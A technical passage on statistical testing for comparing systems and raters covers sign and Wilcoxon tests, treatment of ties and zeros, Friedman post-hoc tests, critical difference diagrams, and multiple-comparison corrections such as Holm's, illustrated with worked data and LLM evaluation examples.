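Seven of the eight raters preferred A to B and seven preferred B to C, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.070 for both pairs. The Wilcoxon test gives smaller p-values because the one rater who disagreed in each pair had a weak preference. When the differences are normally distributed and the sample is large, the sign test needs about 50% more raters to match the Wilcoxon test's power. The Wilcoxon test loses little power compared with a *t*-test, the standard test of whether the mean difference is zero. *Comparison of t vs. Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* cites a relative efficiency of 0.955 for normal data, 1.0 for uniform data, and a minimum of 0.864.

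The test's first drawback is that it assumes symmetry. The 256 patterns are equally likely only if positive and negative differences of each size are equally likely, such as +5 and −5. This follows if the null hypothesis is that the two systems are interchangeable, because swapping their labels reverses every sign. But many researchers describe the test as checking whether the median difference is zero, and then symmetry is an extra assumption that can fail. Suppose that 15 of 30 raters prefer A by about ten points and the other 15 prefer B by about one point. The sign test gives p = 1, but the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.02, because the preferences for A get all the high ranks. That result is reasonable evidence that the systems aren't interchangeable, but not that most raters prefer A.

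The Wilcoxon test also requires the sizes of the differences to be comparable from one rater to the next. Rater 1 preferred B by 3 points. If rater 1 used more of the scale and expressed the same preference as 20 points, the rank of that difference would rise from 3 to 8 and the p-value from 0.039 to 0.195. The sign test would still give 0.070. An analyst who chose the Friedman test because raters use the scale differently therefore loses that protection by switching to Wilcoxon tests for the pairwise comparisons.

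### Differences of zero

Two systems often get the same rating on a scale from 1 to 5. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a language model answers German questions better when made to reason in German. The model answered 585 questions about the world of a German role-playing game and could look up passages from the game's sourcebooks. A larger language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. In each of the ten comparisons between settings, the two answers tied on 40% to 47% of the questions.

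A difference of zero has no sign, so it can't go into either rank sum. Wilcoxon dropped the zeros before ranking. In 1959 Pratt proposed including the zeros in the ranking, as the smallest differences, and then leaving their ranks out of the sums. The other differences therefore get higher ranks than they do under Wilcoxon's method.

In this example, systems A and B each get one rating from 1 to 5 on each of 12 questions. They tie on four questions, and B scores one point higher on two. A scores higher on the other six, by two points on three questions, three points on two questions and four points on one question. Differences of equal size each get the average of the ranks they span.

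| A − B | Number of questions | Rank, zeros dropped | Rank, zeros ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | none | 2.5, not counted |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| +2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| +3 | 2 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| +4 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

With the zeros dropped, the negative ranks add up to 3, and 8 of the 256 sign patterns are at least as extreme, so p = 0.031. With Pratt's method, the negative ranks add up to 11, and 18 patterns are at least as extreme, so p = 0.070. Pratt's method gives B's two narrow wins more weight because the four zeros raise the ranks of small differences proportionally more than those of large ones.

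Pratt's method can give a smaller p-value than dropping the zeros, although SciPy's documentation describes it as more conservative. If four more raters joined the eight in the worked data and each gave A and B the same score, the p-value would stay at 0.039 with the zeros dropped but fall to 0.031 with Pratt's method.

The stronger argument for Pratt's method is that dropping zeros can make the p-value move in the wrong direction when the scores change. Pratt's example has thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero dropped, the two-sided p-value is 0.034. Lowering every difference by half a point should weaken the evidence that the differences tend to be positive. The zero becomes −0.5 and counts against the first system, but the p-value falls to 0.027. With Pratt's method, it rises from 0.024 to 0.027. Derrick and White (2017) simulated paired ratings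 on a five-point scale in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, and also found that Pratt's version kept the false positive rate closer to the intended level than the standard test did.

### Ties and software defaults

Ties between non-zero differences cause a separate problem. The exact p-value is still easy to define by going through all the sign patterns with the tied ranks in place. But printed tables and older exact routines assume ranks of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so programs have often used the normal approximation instead, which can be inaccurate.

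Suppose two systems, A and B, differ by exactly one point on each of 14 questions, and A wins 11 of them. All 14 differences share the rank 7.5, so the Wilcoxon test becomes the sign test. The exact p-value is 0.057, but the normal approximation gives 0.033. The usual continuity correction, which moves the rank sum half a unit towards its mean, hardly helps, because reversing the sign of one difference changes the sum by 7.5.

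SciPy's defaults produce the 0.033. SciPy drops zeros, and when there are zeros or ties it goes through all the sign patterns only for up to 13 differences. For more than 13, it uses the normal approximation without the continuity correction. The documentation warns that, with ties or zeros, the approximation may be inaccurate and the "exact" option isn't exact. It recommends a permutation method, which the user has to request.

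R changed its defaults for this test in 2026. From version 4.6.0, it calculates exact p-values for fewer than 50 values even when there are ties, and it keeps zeros in the ranking, as Pratt proposed. Versions before 4.6.0 dropped zeros and used the normal approximation whenever there were ties. According to the R Project's documentation, Pratt's treatment of zeros also applies to approximate p-values from version 4.7.0. The log *check results fuzzyRankTests*, from automated checks of an R package, shows the old and new results for one data set with both zeros and ties. The rank sum changed from 66.5 to 102 and the p-value from 0.034 to 0.037.

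The change can matter more than that. These are the default results for the 12 questions in the table above:

| Software | Zeros | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R before 4.6.0 | Dropped | Normal approximation | 0.041 |
| R 4.6.0 | Ranked first | Exact | 0.070 |
| SciPy | Dropped | Exact | 0.031 |

The commercial package JMP also uses Pratt's adjustment, but it switches to an approximation based on Student's *t* distribution when there are more than 20 observations. Researchers should therefore report the software version, how they treated zeros and whether the p-value is exact.

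Rounding errors can also break ties. A computer may store two differences of 0.05 as slightly different numbers and give them different ranks. In an example in SciPy's documentation with four pairs of scores, this changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Averages over three raters often have decimals that a computer can't store exactly, so an analyst who uses them should round the differences before running the test.

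### Kornbrot's objection

Hauck and colleagues write that the Wilcoxon test suits ordinal ratings from 1 to 5 because it uses the direction and relative size of the differences but not their exact values. Kornbrot (1990), in *The rank difference test*, had already disputed this kind of reasoning. The objection runs as follows:

1. To rank the differences, the analyst has to know which of any two differences is larger.
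2. The analyst finds this out by subtracting the numbers attached to the categories.
3. On an ordinal scale, any other increasing set of numbers would describe the ratings equally well.
4. A different set of numbers can change which difference is larger, and with it the p-value.

The p-value therefore depends partly on the arbitrary numbers used to code the rating categories. With the usual codes of 1 to 5, a move from 1 to 3 is two points and a move from 4 to 5 is one. If the top category is coded 10 instead of 5, the second move becomes six points. Suppose that, in the usual codes, A beats B by 3 to 1 on seven questions and loses by 4 to 5 on an eighth. The loss is then the smallest difference and p = 0.016, but coding the top category as 10 makes it the largest and raises p to 0.23.

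Only the third premise is easy to dispute, since many researchers would say that the steps of a rating scale are at least roughly equal. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* makes the same argument with a pain scale from 1 to 10, where the test treats a change from 4 to 5 as equal to one from 8 to 9. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* reports Conover's result that the test doesn't need continuous data and can therefore be used with ordinal data. This result answers a worry about ties, but doesn't show that subtracting ordinal codes is meaningful.

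### The rank difference test

Kornbrot's alternative is to rank the scores before subtracting. The analyst ranks all 2*n* scores for the two systems together from lowest to highest, subtracts one system's rank from the other's for each rater, and runs the signed-rank test on the differences. Giving the categories new numbers in the same order doesn't change the ranks, so it can't change the p-value. In the example with seven wins and one loss, the p-value is 0.016 with either set of codes.

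In the worked data, the 16 pooled scores for A and B range from 46 (rater 4 for B) to 74 (rater 7 for A). Raters 2 and 8 both gave A a 70, so those two scores share the rank 14.5.

| Rater | Pooled rank of A | Pooled rank of B | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 13 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
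| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 8 |

Swapping a rater's scores for A and B leaves the pool unchanged and only reverses the sign of that rater's difference, so the same 256 sign patterns apply. The negative rank sum rises from 3 to 4, giving p = 14/256 = 0.055. It rises because rater 4's five-point preference for A was larger than rater 1's three-point preference for B, but is smaller once the scores are ranked in the pool. Few other scores are as low as rater 4's, so those five points become a difference of only two places, while rater 1's three points become three places.

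RDocumentation's *rdt*, the manual page for an R version of the test, says that Kornbrot recommended it for all paired comparisons unless the data are on an interval scale (one with equal steps) and have a known distribution. It also says that the test is more powerful than the sign test and has good power compared with Wilcoxon's. The R version uses the ordinary signed-rank statistic, which differs slightly from Kornbrot's in small samples and should be conservative.

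The test removes the dependence on the numbers used to code the categories, but it doesn't measure how far apart the categories are. The distance between two scores becomes the number of other scores between them, so it depends on the rest of the sample. Differences in raters' leniency also affect the result again, as they do whenever an analyst pools ranks across raters. The test therefore works best when raters use the scale in the same way, even if its steps are unequal.

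### When the sign test is safer

A defender of the Wilcoxon test can reply that equal steps are a tolerable assumption and that nobody would seriously propose the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Derrick and White found that even the paired *t*-test, which relies on the exact sizes of the differences, kept its intended false-positive rate in all their simulations of five-point ratings. They conclude that the *t*-test is "not inappropriate" if the categories are equally spaced. Their simulations show that coarse scales do little harm, but they don't establish the equal spacing that Kornbrot disputes.

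Moderately unequal steps affect at least some comparisons less than Kornbrot's argument might suggest. If the widest step on a five-point scale is less than twice the narrowest, a one-step move is never larger than a two-step move, and a two-step move is never larger than a three-step move. The example with seven wins and one loss would still give a p-value of 0.016.

The ranking of differences that span the same number of steps is more fragile, because any inequality between the steps breaks the ties. Suppose that, in the 14 one-point differences above, A's 11 wins were all by 4 to 3 and its three losses all by 4 to 5. With equal steps, p = 0.057. If the step from 4 to 5 is even slightly wider than the one from 3 to 4, the three losses become the largest differences and p rises to 0.41. If it is slightly narrower, they become the smallest and p falls to 0.001. The result of a *t*-test would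 barely change with such a small change in the codes. The sign test gives 0.057 in all three cases, which makes it the safer choice when most of the differences are a single step.

The sign test is also safer when raters use the scale in very different ways, and it answers the question directly when a researcher wants to know which system more raters prefer. Since Hauck and colleagues report the wins, ties and losses for each comparison, it is easy to set the sign test beside their Wilcoxon tests. These are four of the ten comparisons, before correction for multiple testing:

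| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wilcoxon p | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning against German | 190 | 270 | 125 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| German against French | 182 | 265 | 138 | 0.0027 | 0.016 |
| English against French | 186 | 248 | 151 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| Unconstrained against English | 185 | 245 | 155 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The Wilcoxon test isn't always more powerful than the sign test. Switching reasoning off did better than reasoning in German on a clear majority of the untied questions, but the evidence for this difference is weaker when the sizes of the gaps are taken into account. For German against French, the study's main comparison, the sizes strengthen the evidence. The Holm-corrected p-value is 0.019 with the Wilcoxon test, but would be about 0.08 with the sign test.

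The sizes of the differences may be unreliable here. The judge's instructions were to give a 1 to any answer that seemed to contradict the reference answer. When a researcher rated 50 answers by hand, five ratings differed from the judge's by two points or more. In four of those cases, the judge had given a 1 to an answer that the researcher scored 3 or 4. A mistaken 1 creates a large difference, and the Wilcoxon test gives large differences the most weight. The sign test limits the harm, because each mistake can change only one win, tie or loss.

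## Post-hoc tests based on mean ranks

After a Friedman test, an analyst can compare the systems' mean ranks instead of their raw scores, which the signed-rank test uses one pair at a time. In the worked data, the mean ranks are 1.125 for A, 2.000 for B and 2.875 for C. The gap is 0.875 between A and B, 0.875 between B and C, and 1.75 between A and C. The analyst then needs to know how large a gap chance alone could easily produce.

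### Nemenyi's critical difference

If the systems are interchangeable, the variance of the ranks and the correlation between them give the difference between two mean ranks a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(k+1)/(6n)}$, which is exactly 0.5 for three systems and eight raters. Under the test that Nemenyi proposed in 1963, two systems differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

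$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

The multiplier *q* comes from the distribution of the largest gap among *k* normal values, so the threshold already accounts for the number of pairs. At the 5% level, Demšar gives *q* as 1.960 for two systems, 2.343 for three, 2.728 for five and 3.164 for ten. In the example, the critical difference is 2.343 × 0.5 = 1.17, so only A and C differ significantly. In signed-rank tests on the same data, all three pairs differ significantly, even after Holm's correction.

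The formula is a large-sample approximation, but it also works well for very small samples. University of York's *Critical Values e_α for Multiple Comparisons based on the Friedman Test* gives exact thresholds for differences between rank sums. With three systems and three raters, two rank sums must differ by 6, which happens only if every rater ranks the same system first and the same system last. With four raters, they must differ by at least 7. The formula gives 5.7 and 6.6, which lead to the same decisions because rank sums are whole numbers when there are no ties.

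*Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the exact p-value of any one pair. Before correction for multiple comparisons, it gives 0.104 for A and B and 0.00015 for A and C, compared with 0.080 and 0.00047 from the normal approximation. The exact method also works when raters rank different numbers of systems by design.

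### Critical difference diagrams

Demšar also introduced a diagram that many machine-learning papers now use. It shows the mean ranks along a line, with a bar joining any systems that do not differ significantly. For the worked data, one bar would join A and B and another would join B and C. The data are insufficient to say which group B belongs to, and saying that it belongs to both is the kind of conclusion Demšar calls "statistical nonsense".

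Sometimes the Friedman test is significant but the post-hoc test finds no significant difference between any two systems. Demšar gives an example that compares four versions of a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. The Friedman test is significant at the 5% level (F = 3.69, against a critical value of 2.85). The best and worst mean ranks are 1.964 and 3.143, and the gap of 1.18 is smaller than the critical difference of 1.25. The researcher can therefore conclude only that some of the versions differ. Demšar saw this in only a few of a thousand experiments.

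Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that the diagram's main strength is condensing thousands of results into something easy to read. Friedman's test followed by Nemenyi's is still the default in at least one tool for comparing AI models, according to evaluma's *Frequentist Model Comparison*.

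Mean ranks condense the data so much that a mistake in calculating them can be hard to spot. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) revises the rankings in a large comparison of methods for predicting software bugs. The researchers had run the Nemenyi test with a function from an R package and mistaken a table in its output for the mean ranks. The table held the absolute differences between mean ranks, divided by their standard deviation and multiplied by √2. In their largest comparison, with 135 combinations of methods, true mean ranks could run from 1 to 135, while the values in the table could not exceed 27. Yuming Zhou, a reader, noticed that one method had a better average score than another but a worse rank. The best method stayed the same after the correction, but the reference method of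 training on the same project rose from the middle of the ranking to a close second. Mean ranks always average (*k* + 1)/2, or 2 in the worked example, so an analyst can catch this kind of error by averaging them.

### Conover's test and Dunn's test

Nemenyi's standard deviation of 0.5 is correct if all three systems are interchangeable. But the analyst runs the test because the Friedman test has rejected that hypothesis. Eisinga and colleagues point out that the standard deviation is then usually too large, which reduces the test's power.

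Conover's test, which goes back to Conover and Iman's *On Multiple-Comparisons Procedures*, estimates the noise from the observed ranks instead. The ANOVA on the ranks in the Friedman section left a residual sum of squares of 3.75 with 14 degrees of freedom, which gives a variance of 0.268. The standard error of a difference between two mean ranks is √(2 × 0.268/8) = 0.259, about half of Nemenyi's figure. For A and B, *t* = 0.875/0.259 = 3.38 and p = 0.0045. B and C give the same result, and for A and C *t* is 6.76, so all three pairs differ.

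The test has more power but a weaker guarantee, because in its original form it does not correct for multiple comparisons and relies on the analyst to stop if the Friedman test is not significant. Conover and Iman, whom Eisinga and colleagues quote, called it "merely a convenient yardstick for separating some treatments from others". The Python function described in scikit-posthocs' *scikit_posthocs.posthoc_conover_friedman* applies no correction unless the user asks for one. The R function in Pohlert, *Conover's All-Pairs Comparisons Test for Unreplicated Blocked Data*, corrects by default, but its default method treats the standard error as known exactly. For A and B, that method gives a p-value of about 0.002, smaller than the uncorrected 0.0045. An analyst with few raters should choose Holm's correction in either program.

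Dunn's test is for independent groups. PMCMR's *PCMCR-package* lists it as a follow-up to the Kruskal-Wallis test, which is the counterpart of Friedman's test for independent groups. Dunn's test ranks all 24 scores together and ignores which rater gave them, so differences in the raters' leniency count as noise. The table shows the effect on the worked data.

| Test | A and B | B and C | A and C | Corrected for three comparisons |
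|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Exact rank-sum difference | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.00015 | No |
| Conover | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | < 0.0001 | No |
| Dunn | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.011 | No |

All eight raters scored A above C, yet Dunn's p-value for that pair is about 70 times the exact one. The similarly named *Bonferroni-Dunn test*, which Demšar recommends for comparing several systems with one chosen in advance, is a different procedure. It accounts for the blocks because it uses Nemenyi's formula with a smaller multiplier.

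### How the other systems change the result

A system's mean rank depends on every system in the study, so a test of A against B does too. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that researchers should give up such tests for this reason. In their first example, five algorithms have these accuracies on 20 data sets, with ranks in brackets:

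| Algorithm | Data sets 1–10 | Data sets 11–20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5) | 80 (3) | 4.0 |
| B | 80 (1) | 50 (4) | 2.5 |
| C | 55 (4) | 45 (5) | 4.5 |
| D | 60 (3) | 85 (2) | 2.5 |
| E | 65 (2) | 90 (1) | 1.5 |

A and B each win ten times, by 30 points every time. If they are the only algorithms in the study, the sign test, the signed-rank test and the mean-rank test all give p = 1. With C, D and E included, B finishes four places ahead of A when B wins, because the other three all fall between them, but A finishes only one place ahead when A wins. Their mean ranks are therefore 1.5 apart. This exceeds both the threshold of 1.4 with the Bonferroni correction that Benavoli and colleagues use and Nemenyi's slightly lower threshold, so A and B now differ significantly.

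A does place lower than B in this group of five, so the result is not strictly a false positive. The mistake is reporting that B is better than A.

This could easily happen in a real study. Suppose a researcher compares a new system, three weaker versions of it and a rival on 20 data sets, and the new system and the rival each win on 10. If the weaker versions always finish just behind the new system, the rival comes last whenever it loses. The new system then has a mean rank of 1.5 and the rival 3.0, and the difference is again significant.

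The opposite problem appears in another of Benavoli and colleagues' examples. A's scores are normally distributed around 0 and B's around 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. On 20 data sets, a sign test has a 94% chance of detecting the difference. When three much better algorithms are added, with means of 5, 6 and 7, the mean-rank test has a 4.6% chance of detecting it, even without correction for multiple comparisons. A and B nearly always take the last two places, so their mean ranks are never much more than one place apart. But the formula assumes that each could finish anywhere from first to fifth, which raises the difference in mean rank needed for significance from 0.44 to 0.98. To reach that, B has to beat A on all 20 data sets.

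With Nemenyi's multiplier, the threshold in that example would be 1.36, which cannot be reached. Frontiers Journals' *Pairwise statistical comparisons of multiple algorithms* (2026), a summary of work by Jia, Liu and Zhang, warns that critical differences above 1 are common in machine learning and lead to results that defy common sense. In the worked example, Nemenyi's critical difference is 1.17. If all eight raters had ranked A first, B second and C third, A and B would be exactly one place apart and Nemenyi's test would not separate them, although the sign test would give p = 0.008. Bringing the critical difference below 1 requires 11 raters for three systems, 38 for five and 184 for ten.

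These examples are extreme by design, but Benavoli and colleagues also tested seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. Two of them were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a refinement of it called hidden naive Bayes. The mean-ranks test found a significant difference between these two in seven of the ten possible groups of four that include both. The test statistic was 3.06 in one group and 2.46 in another, against a threshold of 2.64. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.0002 for this pair regardless of which other classifiers are included. Of the 21 pairs, 17 had the same mean-ranks result in every group, so the other classifiers mattered mainly for pairs near the threshold.

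When one system differs from the rest, mean-rank tests can also find false differences among the remaining, equal systems more often than the nominal level allows. Oude Voshaar (1980) proved this in *(k − 1)-Mean Significance Levels of Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons Procedures*. It can happen even when the differing system's scores are only shifted up or down by a constant, if the distributions are very skewed.

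The excess can be small. Suppose nine of ten systems are equally good and score independently, while the tenth always scores at their median. Whenever the tenth system falls between two others, it adds one to the difference between their ranks. The variance of that difference is then 20 instead of the 18.3 that the formula assumes. With many blocks, the chance of finding at least one false difference among the nine is about 6% instead of 5%. If the tenth system always came last, the variance would be only 15 and the test would be conservative.

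### The case for mean ranks

Benavoli and colleagues recommend the signed-rank test or the sign test for each pair, with a correction for multiple comparisons. However, the results of pairwise tests can be circular. Suppose 60 raters compare four systems. Twenty rank them A, B, C, D, another twenty B, C, A, D, and the rest C, A, B, D. Then 40 raters prefer A to B, 40 prefer B to C and 40 prefer C to A. Each of these majorities is significant by the sign test (p = 0.040 after Holm's correction), so the researcher would have to report that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The mean ranks are 2 for A, B and C and 4 for D, so Nemenyi's test would find only that D is worse than the others.

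Nemenyi's test avoids cycles because it scores each system by its mean rank and applies the same threshold to every difference. If one difference is significant, every larger one is too. Eisinga and colleagues note that a test on ranks loses this property if it estimates a separate standard error for each pair, as the Rosenthal-Ferguson test does. However, mean ranks don't show that 40 of 60 raters preferred A to B, which may be what a user choosing between those two wants to know.

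Mean-rank tests also do not subtract scores, so Kornbrot's objection to subtracting ordinal codes does not apply to them. This matters most when raters rank the systems directly, because there are no scores to subtract. Running the signed-rank test on the ranks does not solve this, because the number of places between two systems depends on which others are in the study. In Benavoli and colleagues' first example, a signed-rank test on the ranks of A and B gives p = 0.056, although the same test on the accuracies gives p = 1. For true rankings, the realistic choice is between sign tests, which suit a question about two particular systems, and mean ranks, which suit a question about how a system ranks within a fixed set of systems.

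Many researchers now place the systems by mean rank but draw the bars from Holm-corrected signed-rank tests. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues showed that the diagram is still open to manipulation, using time series classifiers on 108 data sets. When they replaced one classifier with another, two of the remaining classifiers swapped places, and the difference between them became significant. The signed-rank p-value for that pair had not changed, but Holm's correction depends on the other p-values. Swapping in deliberately weakened versions of existing classifiers had the same effect. They propose ordering systems by a measure that doesn't depend on which other systems are compared, such as average accuracy, and reporting each pair's results separately. Averaging suits accuracies better than ratings from people who use the scale differently.

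### Magnitude-aware rank statistics

A recent proposal tries to keep the diagram while taking account of the size of the gaps. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, multiply each rank by a weight before averaging. In each block, a system with score *y* gets the weight

$$w = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{y - y_{\min}}$$

so the best system has a weight of 1 and the weight grows as a score approaches the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst system. Its weight is instead the largest of the others plus the largest jump between successive weights. The method also rescales Nemenyi's critical difference by the spread of the weighted ranks.

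The evidence consists of six synthetic scenarios. In one, method A scores 0.95 and method B 0.50 on 20 data sets, while A scores 0.94 and B 0.95 on another 20. The standard diagram shows no significant difference, while the new method puts A clearly ahead. But if every data set had exactly those accuracies, an ordinary signed-rank test would also favour A, with p below 0.01.

In another scenario, Rajabinasab and colleagues simulate eight methods with random noise. The standard analysis finds that every pair differs, but the new one does not separate method A (base accuracy 0.92) from method D (0.85). They regard this as an advantage because noise could occasionally reverse the order. But with the noise they specify, A would beat D on about 99% of data sets, so the new analysis has missed a real and consistent difference. They report no false-positive rates and advise researchers to keep using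 Holm-corrected signed-rank tests for strict decisions.

The weights can also be very unstable. In the worked data, rater 7 scored A 74, B 62 and C 60. B's weight is 14/2 = 7 and C's is 7 + 6 = 13, so C's weighted rank is 39, nearly half of its total from all eight raters. If rater 7 had given B 61 instead of 62 and left C's score unchanged, C's weighted rank would have been 81.

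## Correcting for several comparisons

The signed-rank tests on the worked data gave p-values of 0.008 for A and C, 0.023 for B and C, and 0.039 for A and B. All three are below 0.05, but that threshold limits the chance of a false positive only in a single test. If the systems were interchangeable and the three tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The tests are not independent, because each system's scores enter two of them, and with many raters the chance is closer to 12%. With eight systems, which make 28 pairs, it is about one half.

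The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the *family*. Comparing every pair of *k* systems gives a family of *m* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests.

### Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections

Bonferroni's correction compares every p-value with α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests and α is the error rate the analyst will accept, usually 0.05. The probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each test has a false-positive rate of at most α/*m*, the probability of at least one false positive is at most α, however closely the tests are related. Equivalently, the analyst can multiply each p-value by *m* and compare the result with α. In the example this gives 0.023, 0.070 and 0.117, so only A and C differ significantly at the 0.05 level.

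Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the analyst can relax the threshold after each rejection:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*.
3. If it is small enough, reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1), the one after with α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and reject nothing further.

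In the example, Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The p-values of 0.008, 0.023 and 0.039 are each below the corresponding threshold, so all three comparisons are significant with Holm's correction, but only the first is with Bonferroni's.

To see why this is safe, suppose that $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, and consider the first of these that the procedure rejects. Every earlier rejection was correct, so there were at most $m - m_0$ of them, and the threshold at this step is at most α/$m_0$. A false positive can therefore happen only if at least one of the $m_0$ true hypotheses has a p-value of α/$m_0$ or less. As in the Bonferroni correction, the probability of that is at most $m_0$ × α/$m_0$ = α. This holds however the tests depend on each other and whichever hypotheses are true.

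Many researchers prefer to report a corrected p-value for each pair. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suspected that public health researchers had neglected Holm's method, which they call "uniformly better" than Bonferroni's, because statisticians described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses. An *adjusted p-value* solves this. If it is below α, the analyst can reject that hypothesis with a family-wise error rate of at most α, as *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* explains. For Holm's method, with the raw p-values in order from $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(m)}$, it is

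$$\tilde p_{(j)} = \max_{i \le j}\ \min\{1,\ (m-i+1)\,p_{(i)}\}$$

The smallest raw p-value in the example becomes 3 × 0.0078 = 0.023, and the next becomes 2 × 0.0234 = 0.047. The largest would stay at 0.039, but the maximum in the formula raises it to 0.047 because Holm's procedure tests A against B only if the difference between B and C is significant.

Under Holm's method, the scores for one system can therefore affect whether two others differ significantly. Suppose rater 8 had scored C at 61 instead of 58. The p-value for B and C would rise from 0.023 to 0.047, making the 0.039 for A and B the second smallest of the three. That is above the second threshold of 0.025, so Holm's method would stop there. Neither B and C nor A and B would then differ significantly, even though the scores for A and B are unchanged.

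### A fourth system, and too few raters

Now suppose the study had included a fourth system, D, whose scores are so erratic that all three comparisons with it have p-values above 0.1. The scores for A, B and C are unchanged, but there are now six pairs. The adjusted p-value for A and C doubles to 6 × 0.0078 = 0.047, just below the threshold. For B and C it is 5 × 0.0234 = 0.117, and for A and B it is 4 × 0.0391 = 0.156, so two of the study's three original findings are no longer significant.

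Even A and C had no room to spare. With *n* raters, the smallest two-sided p-value an exact signed-rank test can give is 2/2ⁿ, when every rater prefers the same system. The sign test has the same minimum. For any pair to survive Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, this minimum must be at most 0.05/*m*, so that

$$2^n \ge 40m = 20k(k-1)$$

| Systems | Pairs | Fewest raters for any significant pair |
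|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 28 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 13 |

With seven raters and four systems, these tests can't detect a significant difference, however good one of the systems is. The required number of raters grows slowly with the number of comparisons, but it is enough only if the raters are unanimous, and a study needs many more to have reasonable power. If the software drops zeros, a rater who gives two systems the same score is left out of the comparison between them. If one of the eight raters had tied A and C, the smallest possible p-value for that pair would be 0.016, or 0.094 after correction for six pairs.

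Tests that rely on random shuffling also have a smallest possible p-value, which is 1/10,000 with 9,999 shuffles. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing language models and tries it on nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for the 36 pairs of models, five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036. That is 36 × 0.0001, so it probably reflects the number of shuffles more than the strength of the evidence.

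The other three gaps, which are the narrowest at 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points, are not significant and also share one adjusted p-value, 0.065. The value repeats because Holm's method carries a large adjusted value forward to larger raw p-values, not to smaller ones as Chandrahas says. The smallest of the three raw p-values must have been about 0.022, which the method multiplied by three. A normal approximation puts all three between about 0.02 and 0.03, so without a correction every gap in the ranking would have counted as significant. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies and couldn't pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test would probably be more powerful, so some of these gaps may be real.

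Chandrahas argues that the family should include all 36 pairs, even though the article reports only eight. This choice would matter a great deal with Bonferroni's method, which would multiply each p-value by 36 instead of 8. It doesn't affect the three doubtful gaps under Holm's method. All the other pairs are clearly significant, so these three have the largest p-values, which are multiplied by 3, 2 and 1 in either family.

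### What one difference implies about the others

Holm's method treats the three null hypotheses as if any combination of them could be true. But if A and C differ, B can't be equal to both. In 1986 Juliet Shaffer used such constraints to relax Holm's thresholds. With three systems, once the analyst has rejected one null hypothesis, at most one of the other two can be true, so both remaining p-values can be compared with the full 0.05. The adjusted p-values in the example become 0.023, 0.023 and 0.039.

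With four systems, the number of true equalities can only be six (all equal), three (three equal and one different), two (two separate pairs), one or none. Shaffer's multipliers are therefore 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, compared with Holm's 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the example with system D, the adjusted p-value for B and C falls from 0.117 to 0.070, which is still not significant.

The same reasoning explains an older habit, which is to run the omnibus test and, if it is significant, compare the pairs without any correction. With three systems there are three cases:

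- If all three are equal, a false positive requires the omnibus test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time.
- If two are equal and the third differs, only one pair can give a false positive, and its own test limits that to 5%.
- If all three differ, there is nothing to reject wrongly.

The family-wise error rate is therefore at most 5%. In the worked data the exact Friedman p-value is 0.00086, so by this argument none of the three raw p-values needs correcting.

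The argument fails with four systems. If A, B and C are equal and D is far worse, the omnibus test will almost certainly reject, and correctly. The analyst then runs three uncorrected tests on equal systems, with a 12% chance of at least one false positive. If nine of ten systems are equal, the chance is more than half. A significant Friedman test therefore does not justify skipping the correction when there are more than three systems.

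Holm's procedure doesn't need an omnibus test, because it controls the error rate on its own. Also requiring a significant Friedman test can only reduce the number of findings. Hommel (1988) describes *closed testing*, a general scheme that covers both approaches. The analyst rejects a hypothesis only after also rejecting every combination that includes it. Testing each combination with Bonferroni's method gives Holm's procedure. With three systems, the only combination is "all equal", and if Friedman's test rejects it, the analyst can test the pairs without correction.

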